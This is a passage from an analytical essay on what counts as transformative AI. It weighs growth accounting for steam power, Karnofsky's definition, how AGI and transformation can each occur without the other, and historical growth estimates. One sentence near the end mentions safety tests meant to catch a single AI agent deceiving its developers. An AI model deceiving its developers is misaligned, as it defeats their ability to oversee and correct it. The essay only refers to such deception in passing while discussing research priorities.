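The other two readings are harder to judge. Crafts warned that growth accounting measures what a technology contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it. Without steam, investors might have put their money into waterwheels and canals, or invested less in everything. The figures therefore cannot establish whether steam was necessary. Nor can they rule it out as a trigger, since a trigger may contribute little to the growth it sets off. Steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in 1810,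 when Muehlhauser suggests the outcome may already have been guaranteed.

Crafts reports that information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, far more than steam ever added in Britain. Differences in how statisticians measure prices explain a little under 0.2 points of that, too little to close the gap. Yet Muehlhauser treats the computer revolution as a much smaller transition than the Industrial Revolution. Evidently, we cannot judge the size of a transition from how much its best-known technology adds to productivity growth each year.

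Technology as a whole mattered much more than steam did. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) found that technological change, including improvements built into new equipment, accounted for all of the acceleration in British labour productivity. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes the essence of the industrial revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention". Kishtainy explains this as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products, and suggests that AI is a new method of invention too. If so, AI's largest effects might be the kind that the research test covers, and growth accounts could credit them to the batteries or medicines that AI helped to invent.

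Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take a similar view of history in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They find no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology has brought about change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Clusters of technologies seem to have done so, perhaps together with other social factors. But they also write that a single critical technology "at least initially" drove each revolution (plant domestication and steam power). The two statements are compatible if steam started a change that it could not have completed alone. Even so, "drove" is a strong word for a technology that was adding 0.01 points a year.

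They suggest that AI may be different because it is arguably a method underlying a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This makes it easier for AI to count as the main driver, partly because the word covers so much. Steam also looks more important when the label includes railways. In Crafts's estimates, stationary engines never added more than 0.14 points a year, and railways brought the peak to 0.38.

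### Growth with many causes

The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution also raised an objection about attribution, aimed at the version of the definition in which transformative AI is software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Suppose growth does rise tenfold, but software's share of the economy stays the same. The new growth depends on software being far better than it used to be, but also on other things. The critic finds it unclear whether such software would be transformative, and doubts that Karnofsky's three tests settle the matter.

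A constant share reveals less than one might think. Let output be

*Y* = *S*^0.1 × *X*^0.9,

where *S* is the amount of software, measured by what it can do, and *X* is everything else that goes into production. If buyers pay for each input according to what it adds to output, software always receives 10% of income, however fast *S* grows. Suppose that *S* and *X* both start out growing at 3% a year, so output does too. Output growth could then rise to 30% in two very different ways:

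- *S* becomes about 10.6 times larger every year, while *X* goes on growing at 3%.
- *S* and *X* both grow at 30%.

Software's share of the economy is 10% throughout. If only *S* speeds up, software accounts for the whole acceleration, but if everything speeds up together, it accounts for a tenth.

"Most significant driver" is a useful standard. AI can meet it without being the only cause or accounting for even half of the change. If four causes contributed 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, the one with 30% would qualify. Software would clearly pass if it alone had sped up, but it would probably fail if everything had sped up together, since something else is likely to have contributed more than a tenth.

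But the ranking may depend on why everything else sped up. If AI designed the new machines and ran the factories that made them, some of the growth in *X* is an effect of AI, and ordinary growth accounting could miss it. Sometimes the causes can't be ranked. If a new kind of robot needs both good software and cheap electricity, removing either one eliminates the entire gain, so both are fully responsible and neither is more significant.

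The result also depends on how people group the causes. Between 1850 and 1870, railways contributed more than twice as much to growth as stationary engines did, so an economist who treated the two as separate technologies would rank stationary engines well below railways. People judging an AI transition would similarly have to decide whether to count chips, data centres and robots as part of AI.

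The "most significant driver" criterion therefore resolves the critic's objection when AI's contribution is both large and separable, but not when AI is one of several causes that depend on each other. The jobs test avoids the problem in many of these cases. If the software behind the faster growth could also do most 2016 jobs at a cost similar to employing people, it would be transformative however little of the growth was attributed to it. But two people could carefully apply all three tests and still disagree about software that cannot do most jobs but contributes to almost every industry without clearly being the main cause of the growth.

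## Why transformative AI and AGI can each arrive without the other

The existence of AGI doesn't entail that transformative AI has happened, or vice versa, though each may make the other more likely. Similarly, a person can have a car or a driving licence without having the other, but someone who has one is more likely than average to have the other.

Transformative AI and AGI can each arrive without the other only if AGI is defined by what AI is able to do. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which could also mean that AI has actually taken over that work. AGI in that sense could hardly exist without a large economic change. The required level of ability matters too. If AGI only has to match an ordinary person, it might arrive and change little. If it has to match the best experts in every field, AI could transform the world while still falling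 short in a few fields.

| | A transition has happened | No transition has happened |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI exists** | Machines with human-level abilities remake the economy | AGI is too expensive, illegal, secret or slow to spread |
| **AGI does not exist** | Narrower systems bring about the transition, for example by speeding up one important science | The world as it was in 2016 |

People now disagree about whether AGI has arrived, but few would say that AI has already caused a change as large as the industrial revolution.

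### Transformation by narrower systems

One of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI without AGI is a system that speeds up particular, very important areas of science but is limited in others. Such a system might predict the properties of any material and find one that makes electricity storage almost free, yet be unable to draft a contract or plan a holiday. Once chemists have the recipe, people can build the factories and power grids without further help from AI. Software has already outperformed people at predicting how proteins fold, an example that Convergence Analysis mentions, so great skill in a single science is possible. Predicting protein folding has not transformed civilisation, however, so a narrow system would need to solve a problem with much larger effects.

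Karnofsky's other main example is AI that interprets large amounts of surveillance data. A police force with a million cameras and one officer for every 50 screens would need 20,000 officers on duty at any moment, or 60,000 over three shifts. Software that recognises faces and actions would replace nearly all of them without having to be good at anything else. Karnofsky left open whether this advance in surveillance would count as transformative, because that would depend on its effects.

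Convergence Analysis offers further scenarios, including narrow AI that ends scarcity by revolutionising energy, and AI that automates a large fraction of current tasks. It describes them as possible without "high level" AGI, meaning the top two levels of Google DeepMind's six-level scale, where systems outperform at least 99% of skilled people. This is a weaker claim than saying that no AGI is necessary, because the scale also includes "Competent AGI", which only has to outperform half of skilled adults. AI that automated a large fraction of all tasks might well reach that level, so the energy scenario is a clearer case of transformation without AGI.

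AI could also transform the world through many systems at once. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of separate services that each do a bounded job. One might design chips and another translate documents, while others develop new services. No single service would have general abilities, but together they could do most of the work in an economy. This would be transformation without AGI if AGI has to be a single system, or if the collection still has important gaps. But a collection that can do any intellectual task is arguably AGI spread over many programs.

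Cotra similarly said in her interview with Filan that many specialised models might jointly cause a transformation before anyone could train one model capable of it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AGI is a useful milestone, also expect people to feel AI's transformative effects long before it is humanlike in every respect. On AI Snake Oil, they describe AI as superhuman in many ways but without a toddler's understanding in others.

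Still, general systems might overtake narrow ones. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra observes that early software for arithmetic and chess was specialised, but developers later automated coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time by training models on a very broad range of material. She expects physical tasks to follow a similar pattern. If she is right, the cheapest way to build an excellent automated chemist may be to build a system that can also do most other things.

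### Four ways AGI could exist and change little

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect. An explosion shows clearly that a bomb works, and the first bombs changed world politics almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use tools. It would play superhuman chess, because it could download and run a chess engine, and it might satisfy some definitions of AGI, but they think it would probably still fail badly at many real-world tasks.

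Even a system that met a stricter definition could leave the economy much as it was, and the simplest reason is price. If AGI cost $480 an hour to run and the people it could replace earned $30, few employers would want it. But if the running cost halved every year, it would reach $30 after four years, which is why Karnofsky considered price a minor problem. A shortage of chips could make the cost fall more slowly. At $480 an hour, AGI would be too expensive for most jobs, such as answering a hotel's telephone, but very cheap for designing a fusion reactor, so it could still bring about a transition through research.

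Governments could also forbid its use. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both for every customer. Developers can also choose to delay their own work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news roundup, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement.

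To prevent a transition, though, a ban would have to hold in every large economy for as long as the technology existed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI knowledge spreads quickly between countries, and in May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Scattered, smaller restrictions are easier to imagine. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

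A company might instead build AGI and keep it secret. Outsiders already find it hard to learn what happens inside the leading laboratories. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

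Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such secrets can last, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from using its own system, so a secret AGI would leave the world unchanged only if its owner made little use of it. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day.

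The most serious obstacle is that useful machines take a long time to spread, especially in the physical world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI and robots could keep themselves running and growing with no human labour. This is much more demanding than being transformative, but the obstacles overlap. Lee recalls visiting Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on pavements. The robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough as far as Lee could tell.

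Lee expects humanoid robots to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable machines. Manufacturing costs fall predictably once production grows, but most employers can't use a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week. Lee also stresses tacit knowledge, the skills nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

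Prices usually fall, laws can change and secrets tend to leak, so a period of AGI without a transition may well be temporary, though slow adoption could prolong this period for decades.

### The premises that link AGI to a transition

Karnofsky called transformative AI "for the most part" a less restrictive term than AGI. He reasoned that a system with human-level abilities would likely pass the jobs test, and so would likely, "though not definitely", meet the one-sentence definition too. Both steps are predictions about the world and don't follow from the definitions alone.

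AGI might fail the jobs test because of its high cost, but also because AGI in the sense Karnofsky quoted only has to do *intellectual* tasks. Software that could do all office work but couldn't pick fruit or lay bricks would pass the jobs test only if office work made up most of the world's jobs or more than half of its wages.

To get from human-level ability to a transition, one needs at least three premises: the system is cheap enough, people may legally use it and its owners let them, and enough of them adopt it in ways that change production. The probability of a transition within a given period after AGI arrives, if it comes about in this way, is then

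P(transition | AGI) = P(cheap) × P(permitted | cheap) × P(adopted | cheap and permitted),

where "adopted" means adopted widely enough to cause the transition. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for the first ten years, the result is 36%. Over fifty years the values might be 0.99, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives 80%. Two people could agree about the long run and disagree sharply about the first decade, and most of the difference would come from adoption.

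Cheap AGI might also help satisfy the other premises. It could advise companies on how to reorganise, design better robots or help write the applications that regulators require. Convergence Analysis suggests that if transformative AI takes the form of powerful agents, "adoption" is the wrong way to think about it, and the speed of change would depend on the agents' goals and abilities. A company has to decide to install accounting software, but an agent that can found its own company does not need existing firms to adopt it. It would still need customers and materials, as well as a legal way to trade unless it broke the law.

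### Whether institutions or automated research set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption will be slow. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, and most of the economic impact comes in the last. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan compares that stage to the electrification of factories. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt them around many small motors, which took decades.

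Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to have transformative effects, but over decades. Such a change could still meet Karnofsky's definition, which includes no requirement about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3% and was remarkable because it continued for so long. If AI remade the world over fifty years, it would be transformative, and their prediction of slow diffusion would also be correct.

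They are less sure that the change will be so large. Faster growth requires removing many bottlenecks, and they expect the weakest sector to limit the rest. If steam power alone had been enough for an industrial revolution, they argue, the Roman Empire would have had one. This is a stronger objection to expecting transformative AI than slow diffusion is, because it concerns whether a transition happens at all.

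In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace. In one of their examples, finding a drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes eight. If AI made the first step instantaneous, a new drug would still take eight years instead of twelve, which is only 1.5 times faster. They treat this as the start of the analysis, because people can then look for ways to speed up the trials, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. On this view, how soon AGI would transform medicine depends partly on what regulators decide.

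Other forecasters expect AI research to speed up so much that these limits matter far less. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, base their forecast mainly on METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They reason that as AI takes over more of the research, it produces better AI, which can take over still more. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly a system that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

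These forecasts are about ability, so if such AI did appear in 2027, it would still have to change the world before it met Karnofsky's one-sentence definition. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but they urge companies and governments to slow it through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeeded, the permission premise would fail, at least for a time.

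Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. This is important evidence about AI companies, where much of the work happens on computers and the people who build the tools can use them the same day. It is much weaker evidence about hospitals, mines or building sites.

The disagreement depends heavily on where AI can learn. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how quickly it can spread. Cotra asks whether AI might instead learn skills where data is plentiful and transfer them to areas where it is scarce. A system that had to spend a year in every hospital before it was useful there would spread slowly, however clever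 it was.

Cotra gives Lee a similar answer about semiconductor factories. She argues that companies could train AI on factory workers' tacit knowledge, because automating that work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently general system could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. She thinks fully self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance within twenty years below 10%. Lee's example of delivery robots is good evidence that engineering is slow today, but it doesn't show how slow engineering would be with many expert AI engineers.

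### How far ability had run ahead by late 2026

By late 2026 AI had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and the November update showed some abilities still improving exponentially. Yet AI's measured effect on US productivity growth was still small through mid-2026.

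One explanation for the small effect on productivity in 2026 is that companies have had too little time to adapt. Most models that can do a day's work are only months old, and even enthusiastic employers need longer than that to reorganise. A delay like this fits the normal-technology view, but it would also be expected early in a much faster transition, so the small effect in 2026 is weak evidence about the size of the effect in 2036.

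The other explanation is that benchmark tasks differ from most work. Developers train models through trial and error with automatic feedback, which works best when a computer can check the answer. As Newsroom America reports, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

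Company data suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside two companies with the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark-based length is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. A system that benchmark trends credit with 33-hour tasks would therefore complete tasks of about one hour at OpenAI with the same reliability.

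The second explanation makes 2026 a poorer example of AGI without transformation. If models excel at problems with checkable answers but have weak judgement, they may lack some of the abilities that AGI requires, which would partly explain why the economy has not been transformed. The evidence does show that AI can outperform experts on very hard tasks without quickly changing the whole economy. It also shows that change can come quickly under favourable conditions. If METR's estimate is right, AI has already greatly sped up research at Anthropic, which can build its own tools and use them without waiting for customers or regulators.

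### What it costs to leave the mechanism open

Karnofsky's definition covers systems that have little in common, and Filan suggested to Cotra that this might be a problem for "concreteness or knowing what you're doing". Someone who wants to make transformative AI safer has to choose which problem to work on. Tests that catch a single agent deceiving its developers would do little about a government's surveillance network, and neither problem has much to do with a sudden fall in the price of energy.

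Cotra responded by keeping more specific models alongside the definition. One is a "virtual human", software that can do the range of things a remote worker can, about as well, cheaply and quickly. She thought this would be enough to transform the world, and perhaps slightly more than enough. She also said that if transformative AI might arrive within 10 to 20 years, there was a good chance of knowing which institutions would build it and what kind of model they would train. The funder could then support much more specific research than if it knew only that something enormous might happen.

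This is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided people remember that the specific model is only one possibility. A funder that prepared for a virtual human could be poorly prepared if many specialised systems transformed the economy first, as Cotra accepted they might. Under the broader definition, that would still be transformative AI, even though it differed from the system the funder had planned for.

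## How large a change the agricultural and industrial revolutions were

Karnofsky's definition covers any kind of AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Economic historians have made rough estimates of the size of both. Each revolution looks enormous by some measures and modest by others, so how demanding the definition is depends on which measure one uses.

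### Muehlhauser's six measures

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) compares human well-being before 1760 with well-being after 1800. The work grew out of an Open Philanthropy investigation, but he published it as a personal project. He looked for measures that scholars had estimated back to about 1000 BC and settled on six. The figures for output per person come from De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), and those for energy and war come from the historian Ian Morris.

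| Measure | Coverage | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | World average | 25 to 30 years before industry, about 36 years more by 2000 |
| Output per person, in 1990 dollars | World average | $90 to $200 up to 1800, $679 in 1900, $6,539 in 2000 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty (under $1 a day) | World, from 1820 | Nearly everyone at first, then a continuous fall |
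| Energy captured per person, as food, fuel and materials | The leading regions of East and West | A very slow rise, then a steep one just after 1800 |
| War-making capacity | The leading regions of East and West | Under 0.2 points everywhere before 1600, 250 points for the West in 2000 |
| Share of people living in a democracy | World, from 1800 | 0.69% in 1800, then a steep rise |

Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods there.

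All six measures improve sharply soon after 1800. In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser sums up recorded history: "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." Life expectancy probably varied by about five years over the whole pre-industrial period, then rose by seven times as much. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy.

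The long flat stretch before 1800 is less well supported than the rise after it. Muehlhauser drew three of the six early lines himself. He used gentle slopes for life expectancy and for poverty before 1820, and he set democracy at zero before 1800 because his source starts in that year. All three lines fit historians' general views, but they aren't based on measurements. He found no usable long-run data on happiness or social ties, and he suspects that happiness may not have improved as dramatically as the rest. He also tried to chart slavery but gave up. That line might have looked quite different, because slavery was still spreading within Africa in the later nineteenth century. He also assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the improvements, which he calls plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove.

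Famous events barely show on these charts. By Muehlhauser's estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people between 1345 and 1353, and the Second World War killed about 2.9%, but population typically recovered from such losses within a few decades. The war appears as a small kink in a rising curve, and the plague does not appear at all, partly because the medieval population data are interpolated between a handful of estimates.

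The Scientific Revolution is a different case because the charts show how people lived, not what made later improvements possible. New physics did little for the health or income of most people alive in 1700. If the Scientific Revolution was a necessary cause of industrialisation, its effects appear on the charts a century or more later, as part of the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser thinks it possible, but very speculative, that the Black Death led to the Renaissance, the Renaissance to modern science, and science to industry.

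The scale of the charts also hides some changes. De Long estimates that output per person rose by more than half between 1300 and 1500, from $89 to $138, but that rise takes up less than 1% of the height of a chart that reaches $6,539. The jump after 1800 is still sharp on a logarithmic chart, where equal percentage changes take up equal heights, so it is more than an effect of scale.

### Growth before and after each revolution

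De Long estimated world output by multiplying population by output per person. The growth rates below come from the version of his totals that does not adjust for the invention of new kinds of goods.

| Period | Growth of world output (% a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 0.0012 | 57,000 years |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.0065 | 11,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06 | 1,100 years |
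| AD 1–1000 | 0.06 | 1,100 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10 | 680 years |
| 1500–1750 | 0.31 | 220 years |
| 1750–1850 | 0.69 | 100 years |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6 | 45 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9 | 36 years |
| 1950–2000 | 4.0 | 18 years |

The economist Robin Hanson divides this history into a few modes, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to De Long's data, with different population figures for the period before 10,000 BC. In his preferred model world output is

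*Y* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*),

where *x* is what the old mode produces, *y* is what the new one produces, and *a* controls how suddenly the new mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the two simply add up. A large *a* gives an abrupt switch and an *a* near zero a very gradual one. Hanson estimated 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which farmers could use to improve their farming.

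The resulting doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry, so growth became well over a hundred times faster at each step. But the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson explained this by arguing that the change to industry was only half finished, and that industry would make up most of the economy only from about 2020. A second model fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and adds an earlier mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson found hard to interpret.

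The choice of model matters if "comparable" means an equal jump in the growth rate. If the next jump matched an earlier one in Hanson's preferred model, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. By that standard, the tenfold acceleration that many forecasters use would be far too small to count as comparable.

### How much the early figures can bear

Estimates of ancient population agree closely, mostly because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's work. De Long noted that the agreement did not mean the estimates were correct, "just that they are the same". The uncertainty range in one widely used database is ±1% for the year 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

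Errors of that size can greatly change an estimated growth rate. If De Long's figure for world output in 1000 is right, but output in AD 1 was 75% higher than his figure, output grew over the first millennium at a rate that would double it in about 8,000 years. The doubling time falls to about 340 years if output in AD 1 was 75% lower. Such errors have less effect on averages over longer periods. They would put the doubling time from 5000 BC to AD 1 at about 840 to 1,600 years, still far shorter than any plausible doubling time for hunters.

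Figures for income are even weaker. De Long observed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when average income was higher. He assumed that this relationship had always held and used it to estimate ancient income from ancient population growth. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that a pattern from a period when people were escaping subsistence applies to periods when they were not. De Long's method shows income rising between AD 1 and 1000, while later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison show it falling slightly. De Long's and Maddison's work still dominates the subject. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for *What We Owe the Future*, a book on the long-term future, found no other long-run estimates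 of world growth that come close to best practice.

Roodman's own method has a similar weakness. He filled gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so his income figure drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, while De Long's rises by 44%. Historians generally think that European survivors of the Black Death became better off because there was more land per person.

Hanson's hunting mode depends partly on an estimate of half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman found an apparent arithmetic error in that estimate. Its assumed area and population density give 9.65 million people, which is more than De Long's figure for 10,000 BC. If the larger number were right, the population of hunters would not have grown steadily.

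Newer research has mostly improved the later part of the record. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) describes an update with income estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Emanuele Felice, quoted in Equitable Growth's *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy*, reports that Europeans in 1500 probably produced more than $1,000 each, while Maddison's estimate was $771. If so, European growth between 1500 and 1800 was slower than Maddison thought, and the later acceleration was larger.

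### One accelerating curve or several steps

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, questions whether history contains separate growth modes at all. Leaving out a small term for depreciation and another for random shocks, his model is

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* were zero, growth would be steady. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46% faster. A larger economy has more people to come up with ideas that everyone can use, and the ideas enlarge the economy further. On a suitable chart, he writes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to gentle undulations around a straight line.

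The model fits well overall, but output was higher than predicted during the first century of industrialisation and has fallen increasingly short of the predictions since 1960. Taken literally, the equation implies that output will become infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman treats this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than economists usually assume.

Nielsen's *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) fits a single hyperbola to Maddison's data from AD 1000 to 1955 and concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth. The paper plots one divided by output, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line but also puts the values for the industrial era close to zero. On De Long's figures, the plotted value for 1900 is only about 6% of the value for 1000, so a large change in the growth rate after 1850 would be hard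 to see.

Ben Garfinkel argued the opposite case in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which set off a long online debate. In that debate, he said that population data up to 1700 are too poor to rule out steady growth through the whole farming era. He also pointed out how different the eras were, since before industry most people farmed, energy came from plants and muscles, news travelled at the speed of a horse or a sailing ship, and organised research hardly existed. A critic replied that population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and that the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point, though the calculation doesn't show whether it did so suddenly or gradually. Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

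Everyone in this dispute accepts that modern growth is much faster than any earlier growth. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, treats that as settled and leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or shifted to a new mode. The answer affects how to use the comparison with AI, because if growth followed one smooth curve, the Industrial Revolution has no natural beginning or end, and its size depends on the dates one picks.

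### Britain's slow revolution

The industrial revolution is usually dated from roughly 1760 to 1830 or 1840, and growth in those years was slow. Crafts and his fellow economic historian Knick Harley revised earlier estimates of British growth downwards. At the rate Crafts found for 1780 to 1831, output per worker would have taken about 174 years to double, compared with 61 years at the rate of the next four decades.

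A few industries can change dramatically while the economy as a whole grows slowly. For example, if an industry that makes up 5% of a hypothetical economy grows by 8% a year while everything else grows by 0.5%, the whole economy grows by less than 0.9%. British cotton mills were transforming their trade while most people still worked much as their grandparents had. Crafts found that steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830.

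The period was a turning point because growth continued. A rate of 1% a year was not unusual enough on its own. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Gregory Clark, who dates sustained growth in income per head, in a favoured group of countries, from around 1820. Another historian he quotes, Willem Jongman, gives late republican Rome and the Dutch Republic as examples of earlier societies that grew richer for a time, but reckons that average incomes never rose above about three times subsistence before industry. In the United States, according to Roodman, income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Over two centuries, growth at that rate multiplies income by about 29.

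### More people, and perhaps worse lives

The agricultural revolution changed the world mainly by increasing the number of people in it.

| Period | Population | Output per person | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 42 times larger | 1.2 times larger | 50 times larger |
| 1750–2000 | 8.7 times larger | 9.2 times larger | 80 times larger |

These are De Long's figures, again without an allowance for new goods. The figure of 1.2 is little more than an assumption about how close early farmers were to subsistence, but the theory behind it is widely accepted. When farming methods improved, more children survived. Families then divided the land into smaller plots, until the average person was about as poor as before. An invention that doubled the harvest could end up supporting twice as many people at the same standard of living.

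Farmers may even have been worse off than hunters. They depended on a few crops and lived close to their animals and to each other, which helps diseases spread. In another post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably with the rise of agriculture, as more people came to live under rigid hierarchies or in slavery, though he is not confident of this. If the very low estimates of life expectancy among prehistoric hunters are right, health may have been improving. Muehlhauser quotes one account in which about half of hunter-gatherer children died before age five, a larger share than in Europe around 1500.

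Both revolutions raised total output, but they differed in their effect on welfare. If "comparable" meant a comparable improvement in people's lives, the agricultural revolution itself might not meet the definition. Karnofsky's choice of it as a benchmark makes sense if he was measuring the size of a change rather than its benefits.

### What "comparable" could measure

A transition could match the two revolutions in at least four respects.

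**Level** is how much larger something becomes, such as the 80-fold rise in world output between 1750 and 2000. Measuring a transition this way requires a time limit, because ordinary growth would otherwise eventually qualify. At a steady 3% a year, the world economy grows 80-fold in about 148 years.

**Growth rate** measures the change by how much faster the economy grows than it did before. The world economy grew about five times faster in 1850–1900 than in 1500–1750, and about thirteen times faster in 1950–2000. After farming spread, it grew about ten times faster in 5000–1000 BC than over the previous five millennia. This test excludes ordinary growth, however long it continues, but it would also exclude a slow, complete remaking of society.

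**Way of life** covers what people do all day, where they live, how long they live and who has power over them. Both revolutions clearly meet this criterion, but there is no agreed scale for measuring changes in way of life, and Muehlhauser's six measures capture only part of them.

**Permanence** is whether the change lasts. European wages rose after the Black Death but later fell back as the population recovered, so that increase was not permanent. Farming has lasted about ten thousand years. But many small changes also last, such as eating with forks, so permanence is useful only alongside one of the other readings.

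### Whether the computer age already qualifies

One critic of the definition gave a figure of thirtyfold growth for 1940–2020, compared with a near-tripling in 1760–1840. If the later period was the larger transition, computers may already have had the impact that would make AI transformative.

The exact multiples depend on how one counts new products. De Long judged that about three-quarters of the world's spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To allow for this, he somewhat arbitrarily multiplied the growth in output per person since then by four. Roodman omits this adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800, and he could not tell by how much.

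| Period | Growth in world output, without new goods | With new goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 1750–1850 | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1940–2000 | 9.0-fold | 13.7-fold |
| 1940–2019 | 18-fold | 27-fold |

De Long gives no figures for 1760 or 1840, so the first row assumes steady growth between the years he does give. The last row uses Roodman's finding that output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth has averaged 3% a year since then, the unadjusted multiple reached about 22 by 2026. The critic's thirtyfold figure is therefore high unless one accepts De Long's adjustment, but the comparison holds with or without it.

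If the definition refers to the level of output, the computer age easily qualifies. World output grew about ninefold between 1750 and 1940, and ninefold again between 1940 and 2000. To exclude computers on this reading, one has to argue that something else produced the later growth. That is at least partly true, since output had already grown 2.6-fold between 1940 and 1965, when few businesses owned a computer.

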